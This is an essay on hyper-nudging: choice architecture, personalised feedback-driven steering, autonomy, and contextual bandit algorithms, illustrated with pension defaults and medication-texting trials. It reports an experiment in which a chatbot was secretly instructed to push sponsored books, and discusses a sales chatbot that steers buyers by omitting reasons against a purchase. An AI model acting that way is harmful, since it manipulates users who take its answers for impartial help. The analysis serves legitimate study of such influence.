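# Hyper-nudging: how learning systems steer people's choices, and what this does to their autonomy

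## Nudges, recommendations and autonomy: the ideas needed first

Hyper-nudging is the practice of steering people's choices with software that suggests or arranges options, records what each person does, and adjusts its next suggestion to fit. The person can still refuse. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) for a personalised and constantly revised version of the nudge, an older technique from behavioural economics. Search engines, online shops and social media feeds steer people this way, and chatbots can too. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such steering manipulates people and whether it leaves them in charge of their own decisions.

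Someone who wants to buy a new novel might tell a chatbot about a book she liked, get a few suggestions with a line or two about each, and pick one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment based on this situation. The participants, all frequent readers of e-books, each chose one title from a real Kindle catalogue, some through an ordinary search page and others by talking to a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. In most versions of the experiment the participants did not know this, and in several the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored titles.

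A reader in that position has trouble telling advice from promotion. Advertisements on a search page have their own slots, and people can learn to scroll past them. In a conversation, as Salvi and colleagues point out, the model that answers the question also chooses which products to mention and how to describe them. Whoever writes the model's instructions can therefore make it serve a seller's aims while its answers read as impartial help. Companies have a motive to do this because these models are expensive to run and usage has grown faster than revenue.

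Actual products vary in how closely they mix advertising with conversation. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and OpenAI began testing advertisements in it in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the ads are labelled, sit apart from the answer and do not influence it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate models and code for ads and answers. This design differs from that of the chatbot in the experiment. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which are chatbots sponsored by a business that users can start talking to after clicking an ad.

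### Choice architecture and the nudge

The book experiment influenced readers through how it presented the options, without forbidding any title or raising its price. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *choice architecture* for the setting in which people meet their options, including the order and wording of the options and what happens to a person who does nothing. A *nudge* is any feature of that setting that changes behaviour predictably without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. *What Is a Nudge?*, a short introductory guide, adds that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid.

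The standard illustration is a school cafeteria. In *Choice Architecture*, a chapter written with John Balz, Thaler and Sunstein (2012) imagine a director of food services who finds by experiment that children eat more of whatever stands at eye level or at either end of the line. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, to make the school the most money, or to maximize sales for the suppliers who pay her the largest bribes. She could also try not to influence what the children choose. But a random order would scatter the salad ingredients along the line, and if each school drew its own order, some children would eat worse than others by luck. Copying what the children would choose "on their own" is no easier, because what they choose depends on where the food stands.

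The director is a *choice architect*, as is anyone who organises the context in which other people decide. Doctors are choice architects when they describe treatments, and so are officials when they lay out a ballot paper. Thaler and Sunstein think most choice architects do not realise that they are.

Nudging is only partly unavoidable, although people often conclude from the cafeteria example that it can't be avoided. The food has to go somewhere, and every arrangement will have effects. But the director doesn't have to pick an arrangement *because of* its effects, and not all reasons for picking one need be equally good. Sometimes the architect can also ask people to make an explicit choice instead of setting a default. Thaler and Sunstein describe how Illinois requires drivers who renew a licence to say whether they wish to donate their organs. Sixty per cent sign up, against a national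 average of 38%.

There is also some disagreement about whether a nudge has to benefit the person nudged. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) defines nudging as aiming at that person's benefit, which would exclude an airline website that pushes unneeded extras. Yet the 2012 chapter itself refers to "wily but malevolent nudgers", such as pushy mortgage brokers, and the bribed cafeteria manager rearranges the food exactly as an honest one would. A wider definition, which doesn't require a benefit, is more practical for software because the dispute is usually about whose benefit the software serves.

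Thaler and Sunstein explain why the position of a fruit bowl matters with a distinction from psychology between a reflective system, which reasons deliberately, and an automatic one, which reacts fast and without what people would ordinarily call thought. For example, Thaler once taught in a room whose doors opened outward but had large wooden handles that looked made for pulling. Students who slipped out early pulled them. Thaler pointed this out to the class, and most of those who left after that still pulled.

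### What a nudge is not: bans, prices and arguments

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) contrast placing healthy food at eye level, which is a nudge, with banning or taxing junk food, which is not. A ban removes an option, and a tax changes its price. Placing food at eye level also differs from arguing for it, because an argument gives a person a reason to weigh, such as the link between diet and heart disease, and placement does not.

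The best-known real nudge allows a rough comparison of these tools. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that offered its staff a 401(k), a retirement plan into which employees pay part of their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. After that, the company automatically enrolled every new employee at 3% of pay unless they declined. Anyone could leave or change the rate later. The company had changed the *default*, which is what happens if a person does nothing.

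Among employees with three to fifteen months of service, 37% of those hired in the year before the change took part in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. Many later accounts, including Frey and Ethayarajh, give the rise as 49% to 86%. But the 49% is the earlier group's rate after another year at the company, when more of them had joined, so that comparison understates the effect. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have explained part of the rise. To check this, Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees who had not been automatically enrolled, one that had waited the full year and one that could join sooner because of the change. At the same length of service, 48.7% of the first group and 49.4% of the second took part, so the waiting period had made almost no difference.

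They then compare the default with a financial incentive and with persuasion. Participation across the company had been 61%, and it would eventually rise by 25 percentage points if newly hired staff stayed in the plan at the rate they had begun. One earlier estimate found that participation rose by about 10 points when employers added fifty cents to each dollar saved, but that gain vanished once the analysis allowed for other differences between companies. In two further studies, seminars, brochures and other financial education raised participation by 8 to 12 points. These figures come from different workplaces and methods, and the 25 points are a projection. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that participation across the whole workforce rose by only 11 points in the first fifteen months, because the default applied only to new staff. Still, the default, which employees could opt out of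 at no cost, appears to have raised participation more than matching contributions or financial education did.

It also left about three quarters of the automatically enrolled participants saving at the default rate of 3%, which its designers may not have wanted. Only about a tenth of participants had chosen that rate before automatic enrollment, when the most common choice was 6%. Much of the difference comes from people who had been putting off the decision and would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculate that roughly 12% of the new employees were saving 3% when they would have joined anyway and picked another rate if left to fill in the form themselves.

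Madrian and Shea offer two explanations for why people kept the default rate: inertia, and that many employees took the default as advice, assuming the company had picked 3% because it was sensible. Employees who took it as advice were responding to a reason, though perhaps a bad one, since a company may set a low rate simply to avoid complaints. This makes a nudge harder to distinguish from an argument than from a ban, because the same default can influence one employee through inattention and another because he takes it as advice.

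### Guiding a decision and making it

Yeung distinguishes two ways software can influence what happens to people. In *automated decision-making*, the system makes the decision, and a human only provides the input. Examples include ticket machines and online lenders' software that approves or rejects loan applications. In *decision guidance*, the system offers suggestions that favour what the choice architect prefers, but the person decides.

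A search engine belongs to the second kind. It ranks hundreds of thousands of pages without blocking any of them. Yeung notes that a searcher will probably look only at the first page or two of results, so whoever controls the ranking has a good deal of control over what she reads. But because she chooses which link to click, it is harder for her to hold someone else responsible than it is for a loan applicant rejected by someone else's machine.

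The same product can guide a customer's choice or make it for her. In November 2026 Amazon began inviting American customers to use a shopping assistant by text message. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, reports that it reorders goods, tracks prices and makes purchases. A customer who asks it for ideas and picks one is receiving guidance. If she tells it to order whatever detergent is cheapest, she still decides to buy detergent but leaves the choice of brand to the assistant.

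### Recommenders, chatbots and learning from feedback

A *recommender* is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse, and puts them in order. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest songs, and social media companies use them to fill feeds. Jesse and Jannach argue that a recommender is already a nudge, even without added labels or bright colours. Showing ten items leaves the rest out of sight, and one of the ten has to come first. If the software blocks an item so that the person cannot reach it even by searching, it has removed one of her options and is no longer just nudging her.

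Recommenders are usually designed to suggest what a person will probably like, which may differ from what would be good for her. Jesse and Jannach give the example of a recipe service that has learned that a user likes unhealthy food. The service could keep suggesting similar dishes, or list those dishes and highlight a healthier one among them. The provider also has its own aims, and some recommenders take account of the profit on each item.

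A *large language model* is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and gives replies that people find useful. A *chatbot* is a product built around such a model. Each time the user types something, the model receives the conversation so far, together with instructions from the company that runs the product, and generates a reply. Users do not normally see those instructions. Salvi and colleagues turned a bookseller's assistant into a promoter of certain books just by giving an ordinary commercial model written instructions to promote them.

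Recommenders and language models are both *learning-based systems*, meaning their outputs come from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A shop could write a rule to show umbrellas on rainy days. A learning system would instead find from past sales that umbrellas sell when it rains, along with other patterns that no one at the shop had thought of.

To learn from *feedback*, such a system also needs a record of what happens after it acts. The system shows something, the person clicks or ignores it, and the software turns the response into a number, the *reward*. It then adjusts itself to show more often what earned a high reward in similar situations. Nobody has to know why a suggestion worked. The people who run the system decide what counts as reward, so it may measure sales or time spent on the site but not whether the customer was glad of the purchase. The ads in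 ChatGPT are a modest example. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past interactions with ads, so what she clicked or dismissed last week affects what she sees today.

A chatbot can also adapt without learning in this sense. If the reader says she hates long novels, it will probably suggest a short one next, because her remark is now part of the model's input. The model itself does not change until its developers train it again.

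### A working definition of autonomy

Autonomy here means governing one's own choices by reasons and values one can endorse, free of control by others. Philosophers define it differently, and the arguments about hyper-nudging depend on details this definition leaves open. Yeung describes a model autonomous decision as one made by a competent, fully informed person who has deliberated rationally and can justify the outcome by reasons they have identified and endorsed.

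Few ordinary decisions come close to that. The employee hired in 1997 who meant to join the pension plan but never found the form saved nothing, and the one hired in 1999 who never looked at her payslip saved 3%, but neither reached that outcome by reasoning. If autonomy requires actual deliberation, both fall short of it, and the new default took away little autonomy that the second employee would otherwise have exercised. A softer requirement, that a person *would* endorse the outcome if she thought about it, might well favour the default, provided she would stand by a rate of 3%. The meaning of "control" is just as unclear. The company let employees opt out but could predict fairly well that most would not. Some writers will call that control, while others will insist that control means removing the choice to opt out.

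The book buyer did deliberate, and she could give reasons for choosing the novel, perhaps good ones. The difficulty is that she got those reasons from the chatbot without knowing that its instructions favoured that novel before she typed anything.

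## What turns a nudge into a hyper-nudge

The American retirement plan with the 3% default gave every new employee the same setting, and the default stayed at 3% no matter how many of them raised their rate or left the plan. Software could set a different default for each employee, record who changes it, and try another the next month. Writers on hyper-nudging have this kind of change in mind, but they disagree about which part matters: the tailoring, the speed, the amount of data, or the fact that the employee would probably never notice.

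### Regulation as a feedback loop

Yeung approaches the subject from the theory of regulation, where scholars describe any system of control as a cycle of three activities: gathering information about what people do, setting a standard for what they should do, and changing their behaviour to meet it. With an ordinary speed limit, police with radar guns gather the information, a legislature sets the standard, and fines change how people drive.

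A regulator can also build the standard into an object. Yeung's example is a car that will not start until its occupants have fastened their seat belts. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, adds a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. These devices compel people, whereas Yeung treats the nudge as a softer use of design and illustrates it with the speed hump. A motorist can still drive over the hump as fast as she likes if she accepts the jolt and perhaps some damage to the car.

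A speed hump slows drivers without a police officer present, but it slows an ambulance as much as a delivery van, and it gathers no information. Yeung compares it with Google Maps, which continuously tracks the car and the traffic, works out the fastest route, and tells the driver where to turn. If she ignores an instruction, the software works out a new route from wherever she is.

According to Yeung, such a system keeps reconfiguring a person's choices in three directions. It adjusts what it shows her to fit her behaviour and surroundings, using a growing profile of her. It also adjusts her choices to trends across the whole population, so a driver may get a detour around a road she has never used because other people's phones are moving slowly along it. The data also flow back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. This doesn't change what the driver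 sees today, but it may later affect what the company shows her in another product.

Yeung also stresses reach. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while Facebook can affect millions of users at once through a single algorithm. In one experiment, it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions they saw affected what they posted. The default on a national tax form also reaches millions, so reach alone doesn't make this a new kind of influence. But the tax form is the same for everyone, so a journalist can get a copy and criticise it. Two neighbours on Facebook see different feeds, and neither can easily check what the other saw.

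### Lanzing's three features and Morozovaite's definition

Lanzing, who applied Yeung's idea to fitness trackers and similar devices, identified three features of hyper-nudges. *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) lists them as dynamism, predictive capacity and hiddenness. A fitness band could have all three. It might move its reminder to the evening after the wearer has ignored it for a week of mornings (dynamism). It might choose six o'clock because people with similar records tend to exercise then (predictive capacity). The wearer might not know why it buzzed at six, or whether anyone profits when she goes for a run (hiddenness).

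The legal scholar Morozovaite (2020), in *Commercial hypernudging*, gives much the same list, though she describes hyper-nudges only as "often" covert. She also adds to the usual definition of a nudge the condition that somebody must intend the influence. In a 2021 article that Mills quotes, she calls hypernudging one of the most sophisticated forms of digital nudging and says it aims to find the right message, means and moment for each user, and to repeat the attempt "as many times as needed". This adds persistence, which is only implicit in Lanzing's list. Persistence also matters in more recent legal writing. Słotwiński, for example, describes a continuous adaptive process rather than a one-time nudge.

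Yeung also calls hyper-nudging "highly potent", but potency should not be part of the definition, because how well a technique works has to be measured. Koralus (2025), who is himself worried about nudging by AI, notes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that researchers find it hard to produce framing effects of a significant size, and that some see no evidence for nudging at all once they correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In Utrecht University's *Setting the dark on fire*, Morozovaite suggests that some targeted advertising is an attempt to hypernudge, but concedes that digital ads have so far had limited success in shaping what consumers want. If the definition required potency, an advertiser whose attempts failed would not be hyper-nudging, and nobody could sensibly ask how often hyper-nudging works.

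### Why personalisation is not enough

Mills, an economist, points out that behavioural scientists already had a reason to want personalised nudges. A nudge that treats different people alike will help some and harm others, which Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity. The 3% default, for example, raised some employees' savings and lowered others'. An employer who set each person's default separately might keep most of the increase and avoid some of the decrease. Yeung's complaint that speed humps also slow ambulances is another example of this problem. A speed hump that flattened itself for ambulances would be a better nudge, but it would still be an ordinary nudge.

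Personalisation doesn't need much technology either. Page, Castleman and Meyer (2020), whose work Mills describes, texted American high-school students about applying for government student aid. Students who hadn't started the form got a reminder to start, those who had done part of it got a reminder to finish, and those who had submitted it got a message about the additional materials they needed. The school districts already had the texting system, and a short script checked each student's progress. Mills firmly says this isn't hyper-nudging.

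Mills then has to explain why Google Maps is a hyper-nudge. Both the texts and Google Maps keep the same method of nudging but change the content according to what the person does. Mills argues that they differ in speed and data. The texts went out perhaps once a week and depended only on the student's progress. Google Maps changes its instructions within seconds and takes account of traffic as well as the driver. Speed and data are connected because a system that acts more often gets more feedback, which it needs to fit each person at each moment.

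Mills's account of hyper-nudges relies little on their being hidden. Several experiments have found that nudges still influence people who have been told about them, and the worry about hidden influence applies to ordinary nudges too. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On this view, a hyper-nudge is an arrangement of many nudges in which a person's response to one determines which comes next, rather than a special type of nudge.

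This definition also covers the student-aid texts that Mills has just rejected, because they too changed over time and in response to feedback. He doesn't address this problem. He excludes the texts only through the stricter requirements in a table comparing the two concepts, where hypernudges always use sophisticated methods such as machine learning and always change as quickly as possible. The speed requirement seems wrong. A program that sends patients one message a week about their medicine, and learns from thousands of replies which message suits which patient, is much slower than Google Maps but learns far more about what influences people.

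### Avoiding, understanding and being experimented on

Thinking of hyper-nudges as systems leads Mills to three costs for the people on the receiving end, which he calls burdens.

The *burden of avoidance* arises because a hyper-nudge continues after a person ignores it. A driver who takes a speed hump at full speed doesn't face another one as a result. In Mills's example, someone who declines to be an organ donor isn't then asked to donate only his kidneys. But a driver who ignores Google Maps immediately gets another instruction, and then another. In Mills's diagram of such a system, the nudging stops only when the person accepts the outcome or abandons the system. Lanzing likewise thought that people could opt out only by quitting the service. Switching off a navigation app is easy, but leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends.

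Persistence can help the user. The driver chose the destination, and she would be annoyed if the app gave up after one missed turn. Persistence becomes a problem when the system pursues a goal that the user doesn't share. Suppose an app repeatedly prompts someone to buy an upgrade, and she has a 95% chance of refusing each time. If her responses are independent, her chance of refusing fifty prompts in a row is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Someone who has already refused twenty times is probably more than 95% likely to refuse again, so the real figure is probably higher. Still, a person can find each prompt easy to refuse and be quite likely to give in eventually.

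The *burden of understanding* is the difficulty of working out how and why one is being nudged. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, Sunstein among them, have proposed letting people set the weights that order their news feed. A user might want recency to count for 25% of a post's score and the number of likes for 50%. Mills writes the simplest version as

$$\text{Score} = Ax + By + Cz$$

where x, y and z might be a post's likes, its recency and its similarity to what the user has engaged with before, and A, B and C are weights that add up to 100%. Even here the user doesn't know how the platform measures similarity, and other people's likes affect her feed in ways that neither she nor they can trace. The real formula is also much longer. In 2013 the engineering manager for Facebook's feed put the number of variables at up to 100,000. A journalist's analysis the next year attributed 75% of the variation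 in the feed to just five, though Mills doubts that it would survive statistical scrutiny. If a platform lets users adjust five variables out of a hundred, someone at the platform has still picked the five.

Mills expects people who cannot follow this to give up and take whatever the system suggests. That conclusion seems hasty. Most drivers couldn't explain how a navigation app finds a route, but they use it sensibly because they know what it is for. Not knowing what a feed's ranking is meant to achieve may matter more than not knowing how it works.

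The *burden of experimentation* comes from how these systems improve. Nobody knows in advance which facts about a person will predict her response, so the operator collects as much data as it can and tries things out on her. Mills describes a more realistic hyper-nudge with the formula

$$p(\text{Outcome}) = f(a, b, c, \ldots N)$$

A hyper-nudging system estimates how likely each arrangement of a choice is to produce the outcome its designers want, given any number of facts about the person and the situation. To estimate this well, it must sometimes show people an arrangement other than the best one found so far. Mills cites a report that Google Maps has sent drivers on slower routes to gather data about roads for which it had little, and another that TikTok periodically shows users videos they may not like to learn more about them. The driver on the slower route loses time to improve a map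 that mostly benefits other people. She may well benefit from other drivers' detours too, but no one asked her whether she wanted to take part.

### Can something costly to avoid still be a nudge?

A nudge is usually defined as something people can avoid easily and with little burden. If hyper-nudges are burdensome to avoid, they seem not to be nudges. Even Yeung's example of a speed hump may not meet this definition. Mills notes that ignoring a speed hump can damage the car or cause a collision, and suggests that a sign with a request to slow down would be closer to a nudge.

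Mills and Sætra (2022) argue in *The autonomous choice architect* that a system that redesigns a choice quickly and often enough may leave a person with no real way to escape its influence, even though she is free to reject each suggestion. They worry that its operator could then say that anyone who disliked the nudge should have ignored it. They tentatively call passing off coercion as a nudge "nudgewashing". Morozovaite similarly writes that hyper-nudges impose no physical constraints but do impose "highly personalised cognitive constraints".

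Mills's distinction between a nudge and a system of nudges resolves much of this. One "recommended for you" box is a nudge because it is easy to ignore. A service that shows such boxes all day is a system of nudges, and the system may be hard to avoid even if each box is easy to ignore. So an operator who shows that a user could have declined each suggestion has not yet shown that she could easily have avoided being steered. To show that, the operator would have to point to an easy way to turn the whole system off, such as a setting that puts the feed in date order.

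### Who designed this nudge?

The cafeteria director can explain why she put the fruit at eye level, but no Facebook employee decides which 300 of the roughly 1,500 posts available each day an average user will see. Software makes that choice, and Mills and Sætra call such software an autonomous choice architect. They argue that a choice architect's work comes down to selecting an option to favour and a technique for favouring it, such as a default or a message about what other people do. A program can make both selections if it has a goal to maximise and data to learn from, although people still have to invent the techniques.

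They use the example of a restaurant to ask who is then responsible. A manager who prints a menu designed to increase profits is responsible for that menu. If she switches to screens that automatically change from one menu to another at 5 p.m., she is still responsible for the change. Now suppose the restaurant belongs to a company with a vast amount of data about each customer. The company uses a deep learning system to arrange a separate menu for each customer in an app, with long-term profit as the only goal. Nobody there can explain why a particular customer got a particular menu, and nobody took part in designing it. Some philosophers think such cases leave a "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not anticipate or control.

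Mills and Sætra reply that people are still involved throughout. People write the program, decide where to use it, tell it what to maximise, choose which parts of the menu it may alter, and shape the data it learns from. Mills and Sætra argue that whoever controls these things is responsible for the results.

This is convincing for the system as a whole, but less so for each menu. Suppose the software puts wine at the top of the menu for a customer who is trying to stop drinking, because customers with similar records spend more when it does. No one at the company chose to do that to him, and perhaps no one foresaw it. But someone let the software move the wine and made profit its only goal. That looks more like negligence than malice, and people can be responsible for negligence.

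Writers disagree about whether a nudge needs an intention behind it. Frey and Ethayarajh define nudges aimed at AI agents by their outcome, so even an incidental change can count. Sunstein goes further and includes choice architecture that no human being is responsible for, such as a sunny day or a steep hill. Koralus objects that one might as well call the uncharted Amazon rainforest garden architecture. The restaurant's menus differ from the weather because somebody intended to influence what customers order, even though nobody intended the particular arrangement. That intention to influence is the one that matters for hyper-nudging, so the choice architect is the company that sets the goal and uses the software to select the arrangement.

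### A definition and some hard cases

*Hyper-nudging* here means steering people with nudges that a system personalises and keeps revising in response to feedback. This definition follows Mills in treating the system as the unit of analysis, and Morozovaite in requiring that somebody intends to steer. It leaves out real-time speed, hiddenness, potency and harm, which vary between systems.

The student-aid texts count as hyper-nudges, contrary to Mills, but they are a borderline case. The script responded to each student's progress but never learned. If a thousand students had ignored the reminder to begin, the next student would have received the same one. Including this harmless case seems better than setting a speed requirement that would exclude the weekly medicine messages.

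Satellite navigation is also a hyper-nudge, provided that it responds to the driver. It shows that hyper-nudging can serve a person's own goal, since the driver chooses the destination. But she might feel differently about being steered if she learned that a restaurant chain had paid for the route to pass one of its restaurants.

Search engines are harder to classify as a group. A ranking that was the same for everyone would be an ordinary nudge, even if engineers updated it every day, because it would not be personalised. In what Morozovaite calls consumer steering, buyers who type the same query see different results based on their data. If the system also revises the order according to what each buyer clicks or buys, it is hyper-nudging. She gives Amazon's ranking as an example of one that could be turned against buyers, and says the company updated it in 2019 to favour its own economic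 interests over relevance.

A personalised discount large enough to matter is not a nudge, because it changes the person's economic incentives. Mills and Sætra blur this distinction when they list dynamic pricing among the techniques of choice architecture. The way a discount is presented can still be a nudge. A shop might learn that one customer responds to a countdown clock and another to a message on payday, and present the same 10% discount to each accordingly. This tailored presentation is hyper-nudging, but the price cut is still an incentive, so an experiment that changed both at once could not show which had worked.

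A dark pattern is an interface built to mislead people or push them into something they did not want. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 action accusing Amazon of using deceptive designs to steer people into Prime subscriptions and making it hard to cancel. A cancellation page that confuses everyone in the same way isn't hyper-nudging, and if it is hard enough to get past, it isn't a nudge either. The two ideas can overlap, though. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* calls habit-forming hypernudges that make people spend more time on a service "hyper-engaging dark patterns", and mentions infinite scroll and push notifications. Infinite scroll by itself is the same for every user, but it becomes part of a hyper-nudge when a recommender fills it with posts chosen for one person and updates the selection as she scrolls.

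The last case is a chatbot that gives someone a sound argument. Ariobumi applies the term "hypernudge" to chatbots that tailor travel plans and product advice to earlier conversations. But a sound argument is not a nudge, and prompts to think fall somewhere between the two. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (2023) counts getting a person to reason before deciding as a nudge, even though the machine's designers do not want to push her towards a particular decision. Koralus, by contrast, proposes asking people questions that open up an inquiry instead of nudging them.

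The chatbot's behaviour is easier to classify if we separate its arguments from how it selects them. Suppose a seller wants a customer to buy an electric car, and there are six good reasons to buy one and four good reasons not to. The chatbot mentions fuel costs, gets a lukewarm reply, and moves on to how quiet the car is. Everything it tells her is true and relevant, and she may be right to be persuaded. Each reason it gives is an argument, but it hyper-nudges her by personalising the order of the reasons, revising that order in response to her answers, and leaving out the four reasons against buying.

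## How a system learns which suggestion works on whom

The car-selling chatbot could move from fuel costs to quietness after one lukewarm reply, without data on which argument had worked on similar customers. To collect that data, software has to try different suggestions on many people and record the results. A common method is the *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that picks one of several actions for a person in a given situation, observes the reward and updates its estimates.

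The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the rest. In the contextual version, she also learns something before each pull, such as the time of day, and the best machine may depend on it.

### One round of the algorithm

Take a program that texts patients about a daily pill. Each round goes like this:

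1. The system observes the context, which is whatever it knows about the patient and the moment, such as her age and whether she took yesterday's pill.
2. It estimates how well each message would work in that context, and chooses one.
3. It sends the message and records the reward, say 1 if she takes the pill and 0 if she doesn't.
4. It updates its estimate for that message in that context, and uses the new estimate in the next round.

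The simplest estimate is the share of people in a group who acted after getting a particular message. If $n$ is the number of times the system has sent that message to that group, including the latest, and $r$ is the latest reward, the update is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{r - \text{old estimate}}{n}$$

Suppose 7 of the first 50 people in a group took their pill after message A. The system then estimates that the message works on 14% of the group. If the 51st person also takes hers, the estimate rises to 8 out of 51, or 15.7%. Real systems usually fit a statistical model instead of keeping a separate tally for every group, so data about a 60-year-old patient also affect the estimate for a 58-year-old.

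A contextual bandit is designed to maximize only the next reward, and its calculations ignore any effect today's message has on tomorrow's situation. It is a simple kind of *reinforcement learning*, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. Other kinds plan many steps ahead, which matters when a system can gain by changing what people want.

### What matching can gain

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 10% of people in each act without any message. Message A raises this to 14% in group 1 but lowers it to 8% in group 2. Message B does the reverse.

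| What the system sends | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A to everyone | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| B to everyone | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Someone who tested either message on the whole population would measure a gain of one percentage point and might conclude that messages hardly matter. A system that learned which group responds to which message would gain four points with the same two messages. With a thousand people in each group, 280 people would act under the system, compared with 220 if everyone got the same message.

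Personalisation helps with these invented numbers. Suppose instead that A gave 14% in both groups and B gave 8% in both. A bandit would learn to send A to everyone and would again reach 14%. It would have learned that A works better, but nothing about who responds to what. If researchers compared its choices with random ones, they would find 14% against 11% in either case. To tell the two cases apart, they would need a third group in which everyone gets the one message that works best on average.

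### Why the system must sometimes send the message that looks worse

A system that always sent the message with the best record so far could settle on the wrong one early. Suppose it begins by sending each message to ten people in group 1. Although A works on 14% of the group, there is a 22% chance that none of the ten people who receive it acts. If that happens and even one person acts after receiving B, the system will rate A at zero, drop it, and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. So a bandit has to *explore*, by sometimes sending a message other than the one with the best record, as well as *exploit* what it has learned. Exploration can give some people worse results, as it did for the drivers whom Google Maps reportedly sent on slower routes.

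One way to explore is to reserve a fixed share of rounds for random choice. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, did this in a trial Google ran with users of its Fitbit activity tracker. For each person and day, the software chose among twelve combinations of a message theme and a time of day. It followed its best estimate with 70% or 80% probability, and otherwise drew one of the twelve at random. Exploring sometimes means choosing a worse message. In the example above, a system that already knew which message suited which group, but still chose at random a fifth of the time, would get 13.4% instead of 14%.

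With *Thompson sampling*, the system instead explores more when its estimates are less certain. For each message, it draws a plausible success rate from the range its data allow, then sends the message with the highest draw. Suppose that in group 1, message A has worked 7 times out of 50 and message B 4 times out of 50. If the system initially treated all success rates as equally likely, A will get the higher draw about four times in five. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and B hardly ever gets the higher draw.

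Learning this takes more data than one might expect. At the success rates in the table, message B still has roughly a one in eight chance of having the better record in group 1 after fifty trials of each message. After four hundred trials of each, the chance is well below one in a hundred. Adding more messages, or more facts about each person, divides the same data among more combinations.

### Pills and sponsored novels

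Nothing in these steps is specific to health. The system gets a number and learns to choose whatever raises it. A system that gets a 1 when a patient takes her pill learns which reminder works on which patient, and the same system would learn which pitch works on which reader if it got a 1 when a reader bought a sponsored novel. The figures in the table would also stay the same, with 10% of readers buying the novel without a pitch, 11% if everyone got the same pitch, and 14% if each reader got a matched pitch.

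Researchers use much the same tools for health apps and online advertising. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, ran their trial on Microsoft Personalizer, a general-purpose product, and used the share of doses each patient had taken the day before as the reward. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, list both health apps and online advertising as uses of reinforcement learning. Tewari and Murphy's survey of the health applications is titled *From Ads to Interventions*.

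The ethical difference depends on whether the reward matches what the person wants. A diabetic who joins a trial about taking medicine presumably wants to take it. The reader wants a good novel, and sales don't measure whether she got one. The shop could reward the system for books that readers finish instead, without changing the algorithm, but it would have to accept losing some sales.

### Learned messages against no messages

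The REINFORCE trial, run by Lauffenburger and colleagues, involved 60 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. All of them got pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded when they took their medicine. For six months, 29 of them also got a daily text. The bandit selected whether the text would stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the dangers of skipping it, say how many days the patient had taken it that week, mention the patient's loved ones, or ask a question. The software then drew a matching text from a bank of 128.

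Patients who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, against 67.7% for the others, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and number of medicines, the gap rose to 13.6 points. The 95% confidence interval was 1.7 to 27.1, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Patients varied far more than the researchers had assumed when they decided how many to recruit.

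Even if the 13.6-point difference is accurate, it can't be attributed to learning, because the control group got no motivational texts. The same reminder every morning might have worked just as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left out a group with generic messages partly to test the greatest effect the program could have.

There is some evidence that the software learned. It favoured warnings at first and later moved towards encouragement, and by the end the features of its messages accounted for over 40% of the daily variation in doses taken. But when the researchers sorted the 29 patients by how they responded, 16 fell into a group that did equally well with every kind of message. This analysis is exploratory and the numbers are small, but if it is right, more than half the patients had little to gain from having messages matched to them.

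A change in what the software sends is also weak evidence that it has learned anything about a particular person. Ghosh and colleagues worked on HeartSteps, a trial in which a bandit algorithm decided five times a day whether to send each of 91 people a suggestion to be active. For one user, the estimates seemed to show that suggestions helped when his recent walking had been steady but not when it had been erratic. Because the algorithm chooses partly at random, such a pattern can arise by chance. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeatedly run the algorithm on simulated users who don't have the pattern and count how often it produces equally striking graphs.

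*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health app that sent daily personalised nudges to 84,764 users for twelve weeks. These users walked 6.17% more than similar users who got no nudges. The larger sample makes this estimate more precise than REINFORCE's, but without a group that got nudges chosen some other way, it again can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of getting messages at all.

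### Learned messages against random ones

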